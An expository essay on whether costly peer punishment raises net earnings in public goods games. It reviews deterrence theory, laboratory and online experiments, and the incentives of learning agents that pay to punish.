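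These results show that credible threats are possible, but they don't favour efficient outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player more than the others could hold them down to. With more than two players, the theorem also requires that the game leave room to reward those who punish. The possible outcomes include universal contribution and many wasteful arrangements. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports that punishment helped enforce a wasteful norm in an experiment where players could punish one another over a group project that was inefficient to contribute to.

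A known last round should make all these threats empty, by the backward induction described earlier. Fudenberg and Maskin show how the threats can remain credible in a long but finite game. If there is a small chance that a player will punish regardless of the cost, other players must allow for it, and even a calculating player gains by keeping a reputation for punishing that way. The participants who still punished in the last round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment behaved like players who punish regardless of the cost.

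### Mistaken fines

Even if every player contributes, mistakes can keep the cost of punishment from falling to zero. Suppose each contribution appears to the others as free riding with probability ε. The players can't simply forgive these cases, because a real free rider would look the same. If they fine everyone who appears to have kept their tokens, a group of n contributors loses on average

n × ε × (f + F)

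in every round.

Mistakes also raise the fine needed for deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain that false acquittals and false convictions both weaken deterrence, because the first lower the expected fine for offending and the second raise the expected fine for obeying. If a fraction a of the offenders who come to the authority's attention go free, and a fraction e of the innocent people who do so pay the fine F, then offending raises a person's expected fine by (1 − a − e) × F, multiplied by the probability of coming to the authority's attention.

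In the token game with no false acquittals, the fine has to be at least 12 / (1 − ε). At k = 3 the group's expected loss per round is then

64 × ε / (1 − ε).

An error rate of 10 per cent costs the group about 7 tokens a round, and one of 20 per cent costs 16. Full contribution earns the group 48 tokens a round more than no contribution, so punishment remains efficient until the error rate reaches 43 per cent. If the group would have contributed half its tokens without punishment, the limit is 27 per cent. A modest error rate therefore doesn't make a working threat inefficient, but it does stop the cost from falling to nothing as the game gets longer.

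Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed the same difficulty in cartels. The firms agree to restrict output, but each sees only the market price, which falls both when a rival overproduces and when demand is weak. If the price falls low enough, the firms raise output for a period and earn poor profits. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes all of these price wars. The firms know this, but they can't abandon the price wars because each firm would then have a reason to overproduce.

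The chance that free riding goes unnoticed adds no fines in a group where everyone contributes, but it weakens the threat. If the others notice free riding only with probability p, the fine has to exceed 12 / p to deter it. A lone free rider holds 44 tokens, so if fines can't take more than a player has earned in the round, no fine is large enough once p falls below 27 per cent.

### People a fine cannot deter

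Some people will offend whatever the penalty, because they gain too much, have too little to lose or don't stop to calculate. Economists have long asked how much to spend on punishing them. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, asked how many offences to permit and how many offenders to leave unpunished. Becker added up the harm from offences (less what offenders gain), the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of the punishments, and looked for the level of enforcement that minimises the total. That level generally leaves some crime.

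The best size of a punishment depends largely on whether the punishment destroys anything. Polinsky and Shavell treat a cash fine as a transfer, so the best fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, plus the state's cost of imposing it. An offender who still goes ahead must gain more than the expected harm. There is no such formula for prison, where a shorter sentence saves money and suffering on each person who offends, but a longer one reduces how many people offend. The best sentence may deter more or less than would be ideal if prison were free. Fines in most public goods experiments are like prison in that nobody receives what the target loses.

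An authority with perfect information would threaten only the people whom the threat would stop. Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, found that such an authority would never impose a sanction. In an example from Shavell's later book chapter, an act causes harm of 100 and the largest feasible penalty costs an offender 50. One group would gain 40 from the act and another 70. The authority should threaten the first group with a penalty of at least 40 and leave the second alone, since punishing the second group would add a cost without preventing the act.

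But the authority usually can't tell the two groups apart. If it announced that it would spare people who can't be deterred, everyone would claim to be one of them. It therefore has to choose between a penalty of 40 for everyone and no penalty. Deterring someone who would gain 40 saves society 60, while punishing someone who gains 70 costs at least the 40 that person suffers. If that were the only cost, the penalty would be worthwhile when there are more than two deterrable people for every three who can't be deterred. If running the prison adds another 50% to that cost, as in another of Shavell's examples, the penalty is worthwhile only when deterrable people outnumber undeterrable ones.

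The same calculation applies to free riders in the token game. Each contribution the threat brings about is worth 12 tokens a round to the group, and fining a free rider who won't change costs 16 tokens at k = 3. If players can't tell which free riders will respond, the threat produces a net gain only if at least 57 per cent of them do. At k = 1 the figure is 67 per cent.

Shavell also gives a general condition for the best sanction when people differ in how much they gain by offending. In the terms used here, with h for the harm each offence does to others, it is

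(h + F/k) × d(F) = (1 + 1/k) × R(F),

where R(F) is the share of people who still offend when the fine is F, and d(F) measures how many are on the verge of giving up. On the left is the benefit of raising the fine slightly. Each person it deters spares others the harm and saves the expense of another punishment. On the right is the extra loss from punishing everyone who offends anyway.

A fine that meets this condition can be the worst one instead of the best. Suppose people's gains are spread evenly between 0 and 24 tokens, each offence costs others 24 tokens, and k is 3. The last column shows the change in the group's total per potential offender, compared with a group in which nobody offends.

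| Fine | Share who still offend | Change in the group's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −12 |
| 6 | 75% | −12.75 |
| 12 | 50% | −11 |
| 18 | 25% | −6.75 |
| 24 | 0% | 0 |

The condition holds at a fine of 4.8 tokens, where the loss is greatest. A small fine deters few people and has to be imposed on all the rest, so the group would do better either to fine heavily or not to fine at all. If it couldn't impose a fine above 9.6 tokens, it should punish no one. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model of an institution, where the best fine was either zero or nearly enough to cancel the advantage of defecting.

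### Ten rounds and fifty rounds

If punishment works mainly as a threat, it should do better when people expect to deal with one another for longer. Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this in 2008, in an experiment that Yong (2008) describes in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*. The 207 participants played in fixed groups of three. Each received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed paid half a token to each member, so a player earned 20 if nobody contributed and 30 if everyone contributed fully. Groups played either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment at k = 3, and knew in advance how many rounds they would play.

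| Effect of punishment, per player per round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Earnings before fees and fines | +1.8 | +4.8 |
| Net earnings | −4.7 | about +3 |

The middle row follows from the contributions, because each contributed token adds half a token to the group's total. The last two rows differ by the sanction cost, which was about 6.5 tokens per player per round in the short game and 1.8 in the long one. Punishment left each player about 47 tokens poorer after the short game's 10 rounds and about 150 tokens richer after the long game's 50 rounds.

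Part of the improvement comes from spreading the early fines over more rounds. But players in the long game also contributed more, punished less and earned more in their first ten rounds than players who knew the game would end after the tenth. The two groups had the same rules and differed at the start only in how long they expected to play. A threat would work through such expectations. Interviewed for Live Science's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter said that in the long run free riders know there are punishers in the group, so "punishment just works as a threat".

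Even in the long game, players first had to establish the threat. Reason's *Spare the Rod, Spoil Society* notes that groups with punishment earned less in the early rounds and overtook the others only later. Earnings collapsed again in the fiftieth and last round, when some players free rode and others still punished them. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a University of Nottingham announcement of the results, attributes that last-round punishment to emotion. If so, emotion also helped make the threat credible in the previous 49 rounds.

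Later experiments found the same early losses and later gains. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, groups that could fine one another earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval, and somewhat less than groups that could do neither, but their earnings rose steadily over the game. For *In the long-run we are all dead*, Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012) ran 30 rounds of the four-player token game at k = 3, with ten groups in each condition. Average earnings over the first 15 rounds were almost identical with and without punishment, at 23.55 and 23.53 tokens, but over the last 15 they were 27.69 with punishment and 22.67 without.

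Engelmann and Nikiforakis also tried a version in which players could see who had punished them and retaliate, for as many stages as anyone wished to continue. Contributions were nearly as high as with ordinary punishment, but some players started feuds and spending on punishment didn't fall. Average earnings in the last 15 rounds were 24.34 tokens, statistically indistinguishable from earnings without punishment. In the experiment of Gächter and colleagues, punishers were anonymous and their targets couldn't retaliate within the round, so punishing cost little beyond the fee. When targets can retaliate, punishers have to expect a higher cost, and the group loses more to fines.

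### Noisy records and stronger fines

Ambrus and Greiner, in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, kept the 50 rounds and groups of three but changed what players could see. The participants, 339 students at the University of New South Wales, contributed either all 20 tokens or none. Everyone saw the true choices in half of the conditions and a public record in the other half. The record showed a contribution as "no contribution" 10 per cent of the time, but it was always correct for players who kept their tokens. Payoffs depended on the true choices, and everyone knew the error rate.

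Within each half, some groups could not punish, some could punish at the usual k of 3, and some could impose stronger fines, with a k of 6. Ordinary fines could not exceed what the target had earned from the public good game in that round. Strong fines had no such limit, so a player could end a round with negative earnings. In the table below, average earnings before sanction costs are calculated from average contributions.

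| | Contribution, out of 20 | Earnings before fees and fines | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records, no punishment | 5.59 | 22.80 | 22.80 |
| Accurate records, ordinary punishment | 12.40 | 26.20 | 23.66 |
| Accurate records, strong punishment | 17.61 | 28.81 | 25.45 |
| Noisy records, no punishment | 4.04 | 22.02 | 22.02 |
| Noisy records, ordinary punishment | 9.60 | 24.80 | 19.10 |
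| Noisy records, strong punishment | 16.04 | 28.02 | 23.48 |

With noisy records, ordinary punishment raised earnings from the public good by 2.78 tokens but destroyed 5.70. Players ended up with less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Net earnings had settled by the second half of the experiment and players were still punishing regularly, so they would not have recovered the loss in a longer game.

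The size of this loss is uncertain because there were only about 20 groups in each condition. Under noise, the loss from ordinary punishment compared with no punishment is not significant in a test of group averages (p = 0.32), but it is significant at the 5 per cent level in a regression on individual earnings. Strong punishment clearly did better than ordinary punishment under noise, but not reliably better than no punishment. The averages form the same U shape as in the example with evenly spread gains, where a moderate fine was worse than either extreme.

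Mistaken fines explain only a small part of the loss. In this game, a player gains 10 tokens by not contributing. Four units of ordinary punishment cost 4 tokens to impose and take 12 from the target, a fine just large enough to deter players from keeping their tokens when one contribution in ten is recorded falsely. A group that always contributed and always imposed this fine would lose 1.6 tokens per player per round to errors and earn 28.4. The actual groups earned 19.10.

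One reason is that the fines were too small. Under ordinary punishment, a player with a record of not contributing lost an average of 4.0 tokens when records were accurate and 6.7 when they were noisy, both less than the 10 tokens gained by keeping the endowment. Under strong punishment, the average loss was about 10 tokens with either kind of record, although players spent no more units on each such record than under ordinary punishment with noisy records. These averages include groups where hardly anyone contributed, so the threat may have been more serious in cooperative groups. Still, many players could free ride, pay the fine and come out ahead, so the group lost both the contribution and the cost of the sanction.

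The other reason is how people reacted to fines. Players who had kept their tokens became more likely to contribute after a fine, by about 4 percentage points for each unit of ordinary punishment and about twice that for strong punishment. Contributors who were fined became less likely to contribute again. They were more forgiving if the public record had been wrong, but even then a larger fine made them less likely to contribute. The calculation of 28.4 tokens leaves out this discouraging effect, because it assumes that contributors keep contributing after an occasional mistaken fine.

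With accurate records, some groups behaved as the argument for threats predicts. Groups that began and ended with everyone contributing did not use punishment in any of the 50 rounds. With noisy records and ordinary punishment, no group both began and ended with everyone contributing.

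## Net earnings in experiments with people

A threat of punishment works best when the fine is large enough to deter, falls only on free riders and provokes no revenge. Groups of real people often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Experimenters have mostly studied these failures separately, changing one rule of the game at a time. They largely agree that punishment raises contributions but disagree about its effect on net earnings.

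### The price and strength of a fine

Nikiforakis and Normann had 120 students play ten rounds of the four-player token game in fixed groups. Six groups could not punish. In the other 24, each token spent on punishment took 1, 2, 3 or 4 tokens from the target, with six groups at each rate. The table gives averages per player per round. The two middle columns are calculated from the contributions and net earnings.

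| | Contribution, out of 20 | Earnings before fees and fines | Sanction cost | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.69 | 22.81 | 0 | 22.81 |
| k = 1 | 8.05 | 24.83 | 2.50 | 22.33 |
| k = 2 | 11.83 | 27.10 | 3.20 | 23.90 |
| k = 3 | 15.87 | 29.52 | 3.37 | 26.15 |
| k = 4 | 17.03 | 30.22 | 2.13 | 28.09 |

Contributions rose with every increase in k, but the sanction cost did not, even though each unit of punishment destroyed 5 tokens at k = 4 and only 2 at k = 1. Over the whole game, players bought 300 units at k = 1 and 102 at k = 4. Players need fewer units when each one imposes a larger fine, and they have fewer free riders to punish once contributions have risen.

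In the first round punishment made every group poorer, since players contributed about as much as they would have without it and also paid for fines. Total earnings overtook those of groups without punishment in round four at k = 4, in round seven at k = 3, and only in the last two rounds at k = 2. At k = 1 they never caught up, but these groups earned more per round in the second half of the game than groups that could not punish (22.74 tokens against 21.12), so they might have caught up in a longer game.

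In the 2008 journal version of their paper, Nikiforakis and Normann conclude that punishment lowers welfare when k is below a threshold. The loss at k = 1 was only half a token per round, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for a gain at k = 3 and k = 4. Contributions also varied widely among groups under the same rule. At k = 1, one group contributed an average of 15.6 tokens and another 2.1.

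Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied the fee as well as the fine, with an unusually broad set of participants. They too found that cooperation lasted only when the fee was low and the fine was high. But players earned least under those conditions, because punishment destroyed more earnings than the extra cooperation produced. Cheaper and stronger punishment helped cooperation in both studies, but where it helped most, net earnings were the lowest in this study and the highest in the other.

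Burnham (2014) tested a far higher ratio of damage to cost in *Public goods with high-powered punishment*. The 96 students played six rounds of the token game and never met the same person twice. A punisher paid 1 token to take 50 from another player, and could do this up to ten times to each of the other three players. Participants began with 1,500 or 2,000 extra tokens to cover such losses.

Average contributions rose from 14.05 tokens in the first round to 19.29 in the last, when 88 per cent of players contributed everything. Over the six rounds, these contributions earned each player 63 tokens more than if nobody had contributed, but fees and fines cost each player 643. The average player ended with a loss of 460 tokens, not counting the extra tokens. Burnham ran no sessions without punishment, but a group that cannot punish averages at least 120 tokens per player, the amount each earns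 if nobody contributes, so punishment left players worse off.

The size of the smallest fine explains much of this result. A free rider gains 12 tokens in this game, so a fine slightly above 12 would deter one, and at k = 50 it would cost the punisher about a quarter of a token. But Burnham's players had to spend at least one whole token, which removed 50 from the target and so destroyed 51 in total. To recover that loss, the group would have to contribute 85 extra tokens, more than the 80 that four players receive in a round. As in the imitation models with a fixed fee, a higher k here meant a larger fine whether or not the group needed one.

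Players kept punishing each other even after nearly everyone cooperated. The average player received 1.47 units of punishment in the first round and 2.99 in the last. Burnham's averages imply that two thirds of the punishment in the last round fell on players who had contributed all 20 tokens. Those players lost an average of 115 tokens each.

### Fines on people who contribute

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared how students in 16 cities used punishment. The 1,120 participants played the token game in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment at k = 3 and ten without. Targets did not learn who had punished them. The researchers recruited undergraduates of similar age and class background to limit other differences between the cities.

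Antisocial punishment means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. The term is broader than misdirected punishment because it includes one free rider fining another. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, players punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as people who had given less. Punishment of free riders varied much less between cities.

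Average contributions ranged across cities from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens without punishment and from about 6 to 18 with it. With punishment, the same rules and prices produced nearly full cooperation in some cities and very little in others, and contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common. Net earnings also differed greatly. When everyone contributes 6 tokens, each player earns only about 3.5 tokens more than if no one contributed. Each unit of punishment destroys 4 tokens, so a group at that level loses the whole gain if it uses even one unit per player per round.

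Free riders also responded less to fines in cities with more antisocial punishment (correlation −0.87). One possible reason is that a free rider has little to gain by contributing if contributors are fined too, just as false convictions weaken the law's deterrent effect. Another is that people in some places may feel less ashamed when others punish them.

The review *Punishment: one tool, many uses* points out that many studies report players contributing more in the round after they are fined, but do not account for what the rest of the group was doing. A player who was only matching the others' contributions would look the same. This problem affects claims about why punishment works more than it affects comparisons of net earnings between groups that could punish and groups that could not.

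Revenge accounts for some antisocial punishment. In the combined data from all 16 cities, players who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next, although the pattern was clear in only about half of the individual cities. Since players did not know who had fined them, they may have guessed that it was the high contributors. In a game that allowed many stages of punishment in each round, Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) found that players did not use the first stage to punish people who had been more cooperative than themselves. They infer that antisocial punishment in ordinary experiments, which have only one stage, is mostly retaliation in advance by players who expect to be fined.

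Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against behavior such as tax evasion. A correlation across 16 groups of students can't show whether institutions shape how people punish or something else shapes both. Still, the differences between countries make a result from Boston or Nottingham a poor guide to what the same rules would do elsewhere.

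### Retaliation

Players who know who punished them can take revenge. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) studied this with 104 participants, who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs with a series of randomly chosen partners. After each round, there was a three-in-four chance of another with the same partner. A player could cooperate by paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 (or 3, in a second version), or defect by taking 1 unit from the partner. In half of the sessions, a player could instead pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

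The effect on average payoffs can be calculated from how often players made each choice. Cooperating adds 1 or 2 units to the pair's total, punishing subtracts 5, and defecting only moves 1 unit from one player to the other.

| | Share of choices that were cooperation | Share that were punishment | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner receives 2, no punishment | 21.2% | | 0.21 |
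| Partner receives 2, punishment | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| Partner receives 3, no punishment | 43.0% | | 0.86 |
| Partner receives 3, punishment | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

The option to punish more than doubled cooperation in the first version, but Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in payoffs in either version. Punishment rarely restored cooperation after a defection, and it sometimes started a series of punishments from both sides. One weakness of the comparison is that each row of the table comes from a single session of 22 to 30 people who all played with one another.

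The paper's title refers to a second finding, that players who punished more earned less. In the first version, the five top earners never punished. Punishers and non-punishers cooperated equally often, so the higher earners were not simply people who defected more.

The immediate loss from punishing could explain most of the gap in earnings between winners and losers. Punishing costs 1 unit and defecting would have gained 1, so a player who punishes instead of defecting always gives up 2 units immediately. Each additional punishment went with a fall of 0.03 to 0.04 units in average payoff per round, or 2 to 3 units in total over the 79 rounds that a typical participant played. That is not much more than the immediate loss, and only the difference needs another explanation, such as retaliation.

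Players who punished may have earned less because of bad luck, since a player who meets more defectors has more reason to punish and would earn less anyway. Dreber and colleagues tested for this by comparing how players responded when a partner defected. Those who tended to punish still earned less than those who defected in return. This comparison accounts for the number of defections a player faced, but not for the kind of partner. Someone whose partners kept defecting regardless might turn to punishment after trying everything else. Only an experiment that randomly assigned who punished, and when, could separate the effect of punishing from the effect of having such partners.

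Even if punishing did reduce the punisher's own earnings, the group might still benefit. Second-order free riders pay no punishment fees, so the top earners in a group should be people who don't punish, even where punishment raises everyone's earnings. Efficiency should therefore be judged by average payoffs across sessions rather than by players' rankings within a session, and those averages show no clear gain or loss.

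Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, objects to the design. In most experiments players first decide whether to contribute and then whether to punish, but in this experiment a player had to give up cooperating in order to punish. Pairs also have little need for a separate punishment, because a player can respond to a defector by defecting. In a larger group, a fine has the advantage of hitting only the free rider, while refusing to contribute also hurts those who cooperated.

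Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, added punishment to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between strong and weak players. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated, and punishing them as well made no further difference. In some circumstances, punishment made them more likely to defect again and retaliate. This suggests that punishment does poorly in pairs even when players don't have to choose between punishing and cooperating. The experiment does not address the second part of Roberts's objection, which is about larger groups.

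Some experiments with groups of four let punished players retaliate. Nikiforakis and Normann mention earlier work by Nikiforakis in which players in a public goods game had one opportunity to do so. Contributions fell, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. In the 30-round experiment by Engelmann and Nikiforakis, retaliation mainly prolonged the punishing. Players who could retaliate kept the same identifying number throughout, so they could continue a feud from one round to the next. In the last 15 rounds, fees and fines destroyed about 3.2 tokens per player per round in these groups, compared with 1.2 in groups where punishers were anonymous. But with only ten groups under each rule, the difference in net earnings could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.33).

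Outside the laboratory, fear of retaliation may also distort which offences people punish, leaving the threat of punishment weakest for the serious offences that a group most needs to deter. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports a field experiment in which people were no more likely to punish serious violations than minor ones, and worried more about retaliation when the violation was serious.

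### Varying 14 parameters at once

These experiments differ in group size, number of rounds, prices, participants and what players could see, so it is hard to tell which difference is responsible when their results conflict. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, varied many of these features together in a single experiment with 7,100 online participants. Everyone played with the same software and received 20 coins per round. The rest of the game could vary in 14 ways:

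| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Punishment | Available or not |
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Length | 1 to 30 rounds |
| Players know the number of rounds | Yes or no |
| Return to each player per coin contributed | 0.06 to 0.7 coins |
| Contributions | Any amount, or all or nothing |
| Starting position | Coins begin with the player (opt-in) or in the common fund (opt-out) |
| Chat window | Yes or no |
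| Players see what others earned | Yes or no |
| Players see who punished or rewarded whom | Yes or no |
| Price of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Loss to the target per coin spent on punishment (k) | 1 to 4 coins |
| Rewards | Available or not |
| Gain to the recipient per coin spent on rewards | 0.5 to 1.5 coins |

In the first wave, Alsobay and colleagues spread 320 combinations evenly over this range, in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. They ran most combinations once, which gave them many settings to learn from but an imprecise result for each. In the second wave, they chose 20 new settings at random and had 8 to 12 groups play each one with punishment and about as many without. They registered the settings and sample sizes in advance.

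Earnings from such different games are not directly comparable. A total of 100 coins might be excellent in one and poor in another. Alsobay and colleagues therefore use normalised efficiency, which is

(E − D) / (C − D),

where E is the group's net earnings, D is what it would earn if nobody contributed or punished, and C is what it would earn if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished or rewarded anyone. The score is 0 for a group that achieves nothing and 1 for full cooperation at no cost. In the token game D is 80 tokens and C is 128. The group with one free rider earned 116 tokens if nobody punished, a score of 0.75. After the three contributors bought five units of punishment it had 96, a score of 0.33.

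A group that punishes heavily can score below 0, and the average score in Burnham's experiment was about −8. Rewards can lift a group above 1. In one game, 15 players arranged over chat for everyone to spend all their coins rewarding one another, and they earned so much that Alsobay and colleagues excluded the game as an outlier.

On average, punishment increased contributions and reduced efficiency in both waves:

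| | Contributions without punishment | Contributions with punishment | Efficiency without punishment | Efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second wave | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Before fees, fines and rewards, a group's normalised efficiency is the share of coins it contributes. The extra contributions in the first wave should therefore have raised efficiency by about 0.07. Efficiency instead fell by 0.08, so punishment destroyed roughly twice as much as it added. In the second wave, it destroyed about one and a half times as much as it added. These ratios are approximate because many groups could also use rewards. The fall in efficiency is statistically significant in the first wave (p = 0.005) but narrowly misses significance in the second (p = 0.056).

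A few groups with little to gain from cooperating can also pull the average down a long way, because the measure divides changes in earnings by the gain from full cooperation. If contributions are multiplied by only 1.1, full cooperation gains each player 2 coins a round, so a sanction cost of 4 coins per player lowers the score by 2. In the token game, full cooperation gains each player 12 tokens, so a cost of 4 tokens lowers the score by only 0.33.

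The effect of punishment varied widely between settings, which the averages don't show. In the second wave, punishment reduced efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in the setting where it did worst, and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the setting where it did best. The first wave includes a larger gain, of 43 per cent. Alsobay and colleagues had run each setting in that wave only once, so they calculated this figure by pooling similar settings into 20 clusters.

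The best and worst of 20 results will look extreme partly by chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between settings account for about 37 per cent of the variation in the second wave, and sampling error for the rest. The true effects probably cover a narrower range than the observed ones, but statistical tests indicate that they vary. Differences in software or recruitment might explain such variation between separate studies, but they cannot explain it within the second wave.

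### Predicting where punishment helps

Someone considering punishment can see how a group does without it but has to guess how the group would do with it. Alsobay and colleagues gave this task to several statistical models and 553 people. For each of the 20 second-wave settings, forecasters received the rules and the average efficiency without punishment, and predicted the efficiency with punishment. Efficiency was net earnings as a percentage of what full cooperation would earn, a simpler measure than the normalised one.

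The best model was an elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks the weight of any input that adds little. It used the parameters singly and in pairs, and was trained on 150 pairs of first-wave games. The table compares its root mean squared error, a measure of typical prediction error that gives large errors more weight, with that of the alternatives.

| Prediction | Error, in percentage points |
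|---|---|
| Elastic net | 4.5 |
| Average forecast of 500 laypeople | 6.4 |
| Average forecast of 53 experts | 6.5 |
| First-wave average for every setting | 6.6 |
| No effect of punishment | 7.1 |

The model explained about half of the variation between settings that the first-wave average left unexplained. The experts' average forecast explained almost none of it, and no individual forecaster beat the model. This is limited evidence against expertise, because only six of the experts were recruited for having written papers on public goods games, and the typical expert spent half a minute on each prediction. With only 20 settings, the model's advantage over the experts' average was also not quite statistically significant. Still, forecasters could hardly tell where punishment would help, even though they knew the rules and the results without punishment.

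To find out which parameters the model's predictions depended on most, Alsobay and colleagues shuffled the values of one parameter at a time among the 20 settings, so that the model was given incorrect values, and measured how much its error grew. The error grew by 60 per cent when they shuffled whether players could chat, and by 18 per cent when they shuffled whether coins began in the common fund. The third most important parameter was whether contributions were all or nothing. Shuffling the length of the game increased the error by 11.5 per cent, and shuffling the availability of rewards increased it by 4.6 per cent.

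Players who can talk can agree on how much everyone should contribute and what deserves a fine, which should make punishment less arbitrary and revenge less likely. They can also agree on who will punish. If three contributors in the token game each fine the fourth player 12 tokens at k = 3 without consulting each other, they destroy 48 tokens, even though one fine would have been enough. That is everything the group could gain from full cooperation in that round. They might also all wait for someone else to act. Alsobay and colleagues suggest explanations of this kind, but their experiment did not test them.

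The estimate that communication matters three times as much as anything else may be too high, for a statistical reason. The model's inputs included each setting's efficiency without punishment, but in the first wave this usually came from one group, which is an unreliable guide to how such groups normally do. Talking increases cooperation even when nobody can punish, so information on whether players could talk would help the model estimate the normal level of cooperation, apart from any effect on punishment. Communication was also the most important parameter in the four other models that Alsobay and colleagues tried.

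Longer games made punishment more efficient only when players could chat. This fits the idea that groups pay to establish a norm early and then need few fines to maintain it, if talking lets them agree on the norm. The effect was weaker when players could see one another's earnings, perhaps because they noticed that players who left the punishing to others earned more.

Alsobay and colleagues found no average benefit from longer games alone when groups could not chat. The 50-round and 30-round laboratory experiments seem to contradict this, since punishment became more efficient over time in groups that could not talk. Those groups had three or four members, anonymous punishers and a k of 3. The settings without chat in Alsobay and colleagues' study included groups of up to 20, visible punishers and a k as low as 1, and none lasted longer than 30 rounds. An average over all these settings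 doesn't rule out a benefit from longer games in small groups with strong fines.

The starting position of the coins had no consistent effect either. Starting them in the common fund, so that players had to withdraw what they wanted to keep, made punishment more efficient if players could withdraw any amount, but less efficient if they had to withdraw all or nothing. Alsobay and colleagues had no theory that predicted this reversal.

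In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the four researchers, warns against applying such findings directly to vaccination or recycling. Almaatouq says policymakers who want to know what effect a measure would have should run this kind of experiment in their own setting.

### Why the fine-to-fee ratio hardly improved the predictions

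Of the parameters Alsobay and colleagues tested, k contributed least to the model's predictions, and shuffling it barely changed the model's errors. Yet Nikiforakis and Normann had found that raising k from 1 to 4 doubled contributions and added almost 6 tokens per round to net earnings. Both studies used the same range of ratios, so the range can't explain the conflict. Because that range is limited, the newer result doesn't apply to extreme cases such as Burnham's.

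Alsobay and colleagues offer two interpretations. The mechanics of punishment may matter less than the circumstances in which people use it, or the model may have overfitted, learning accidental patterns in the first-wave data about k that did not hold in the second wave. The shuffling test measures how useful a parameter is to a particular model. If the model has learned the wrong relationship between k and efficiency, giving it false values of k will barely worsen its predictions, even if k has a large effect on real groups. Such a mistake is quite possible, because the model had 150 pairs of games from which to learn the effects of 13 parameters and all their combinations.

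Another likely reason is that the online groups already cooperated a lot without punishment. They contributed 73 per cent of their coins, compared with 23 per cent in Nikiforakis and Normann's laboratory groups. On the normalised scale, the laboratory groups rose from 0.23 without punishment to 0.67 at k = 4. The online groups started at 0.71, so they couldn't gain that much at any ratio. *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) found direct evidence for this in the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma in which a player does best to cooperate if the other doesn't. When severe and mild punishment cost the punisher the same, severe punishment had a clear advantage only if people were very unlikely to cooperate without it.

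People who play online may also punish less. *Conducting interactive experiments online* reports that online participants used 7 per cent of their opportunities to punish, against 17 per cent in the laboratory. Their punishments were equally severe, and they earned more on average (26.91 points per round against 22.64). The strength of a fine matters less when players rarely impose one.

A higher k may also raise net earnings in some settings and lower them in others. It strengthens the threat of punishment, but if the fee per unit stays the same, it also makes every fine more destructive, including fines on contributors. The stronger threat had the larger effect in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, and also when Ambrus and Greiner doubled k from 3 to 6. In the experiments of Egas and Riedl and of Burnham, strong punishment maintained cooperation at a loss. The average effect over many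 settings could therefore be close to zero even if k mattered in most of them. The elastic net's pairs of parameters could in principle have revealed this, but there was little data for each pair.

The laboratory evidence that the ratio k affects contributions therefore stands, at least for small groups that can't talk and would otherwise contribute little. The effect of k on net earnings is less predictable. An experiment could show whether k matters mainly where people would otherwise free ride if it varied k in several settings with low initial cooperation and used many groups in each.

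## What happens when a learning agent pays for punishing out of its own reward

Many laboratory participants paid to punish even when they could not expect to profit, which Fehr and Gächter attributed to anger. A reinforcement learning agent has no such motive unless its designer adds one. If fees come out of its training reward, it will keep punishing only if it learns that this raises its later reward by changing how other agents behave.

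### The punisher's own account

In the four-player token game at k = 3, if a fined defector contributes for one round, the punisher gains 8 tokens, twice the fee for a fine large enough to deter. But the other two contributors gain the same 8 tokens without paying the fee, so each contributor would prefer someone else to punish.

Roberts works out the individual's incentives in *When Punishment Pays*. Suppose that one fine makes the free rider contribute for one round and that further fines add nothing. A contributor's gain is then:

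| | Nobody else punishes | Someone else punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Punish | 4 | 4 |
| Don't punish | 0 | 8 |

Second-order free riding doesn't eliminate punishment here, because a contributor who expects nobody else to punish gains 4 tokens by punishing. As in the snowdrift game, the best choice is the opposite of what the others do. But second-order free riding does make punishment unreliable. If the three contributors decide independently and with the same probability, in equilibrium each punishes about 29 per cent of the time, and the free rider escapes punishment 35 per cent of the time. With two contributors the free rider would escape 25 per cent of the time, and this figure approaches 50 per cent as the number of possible punishers grows.

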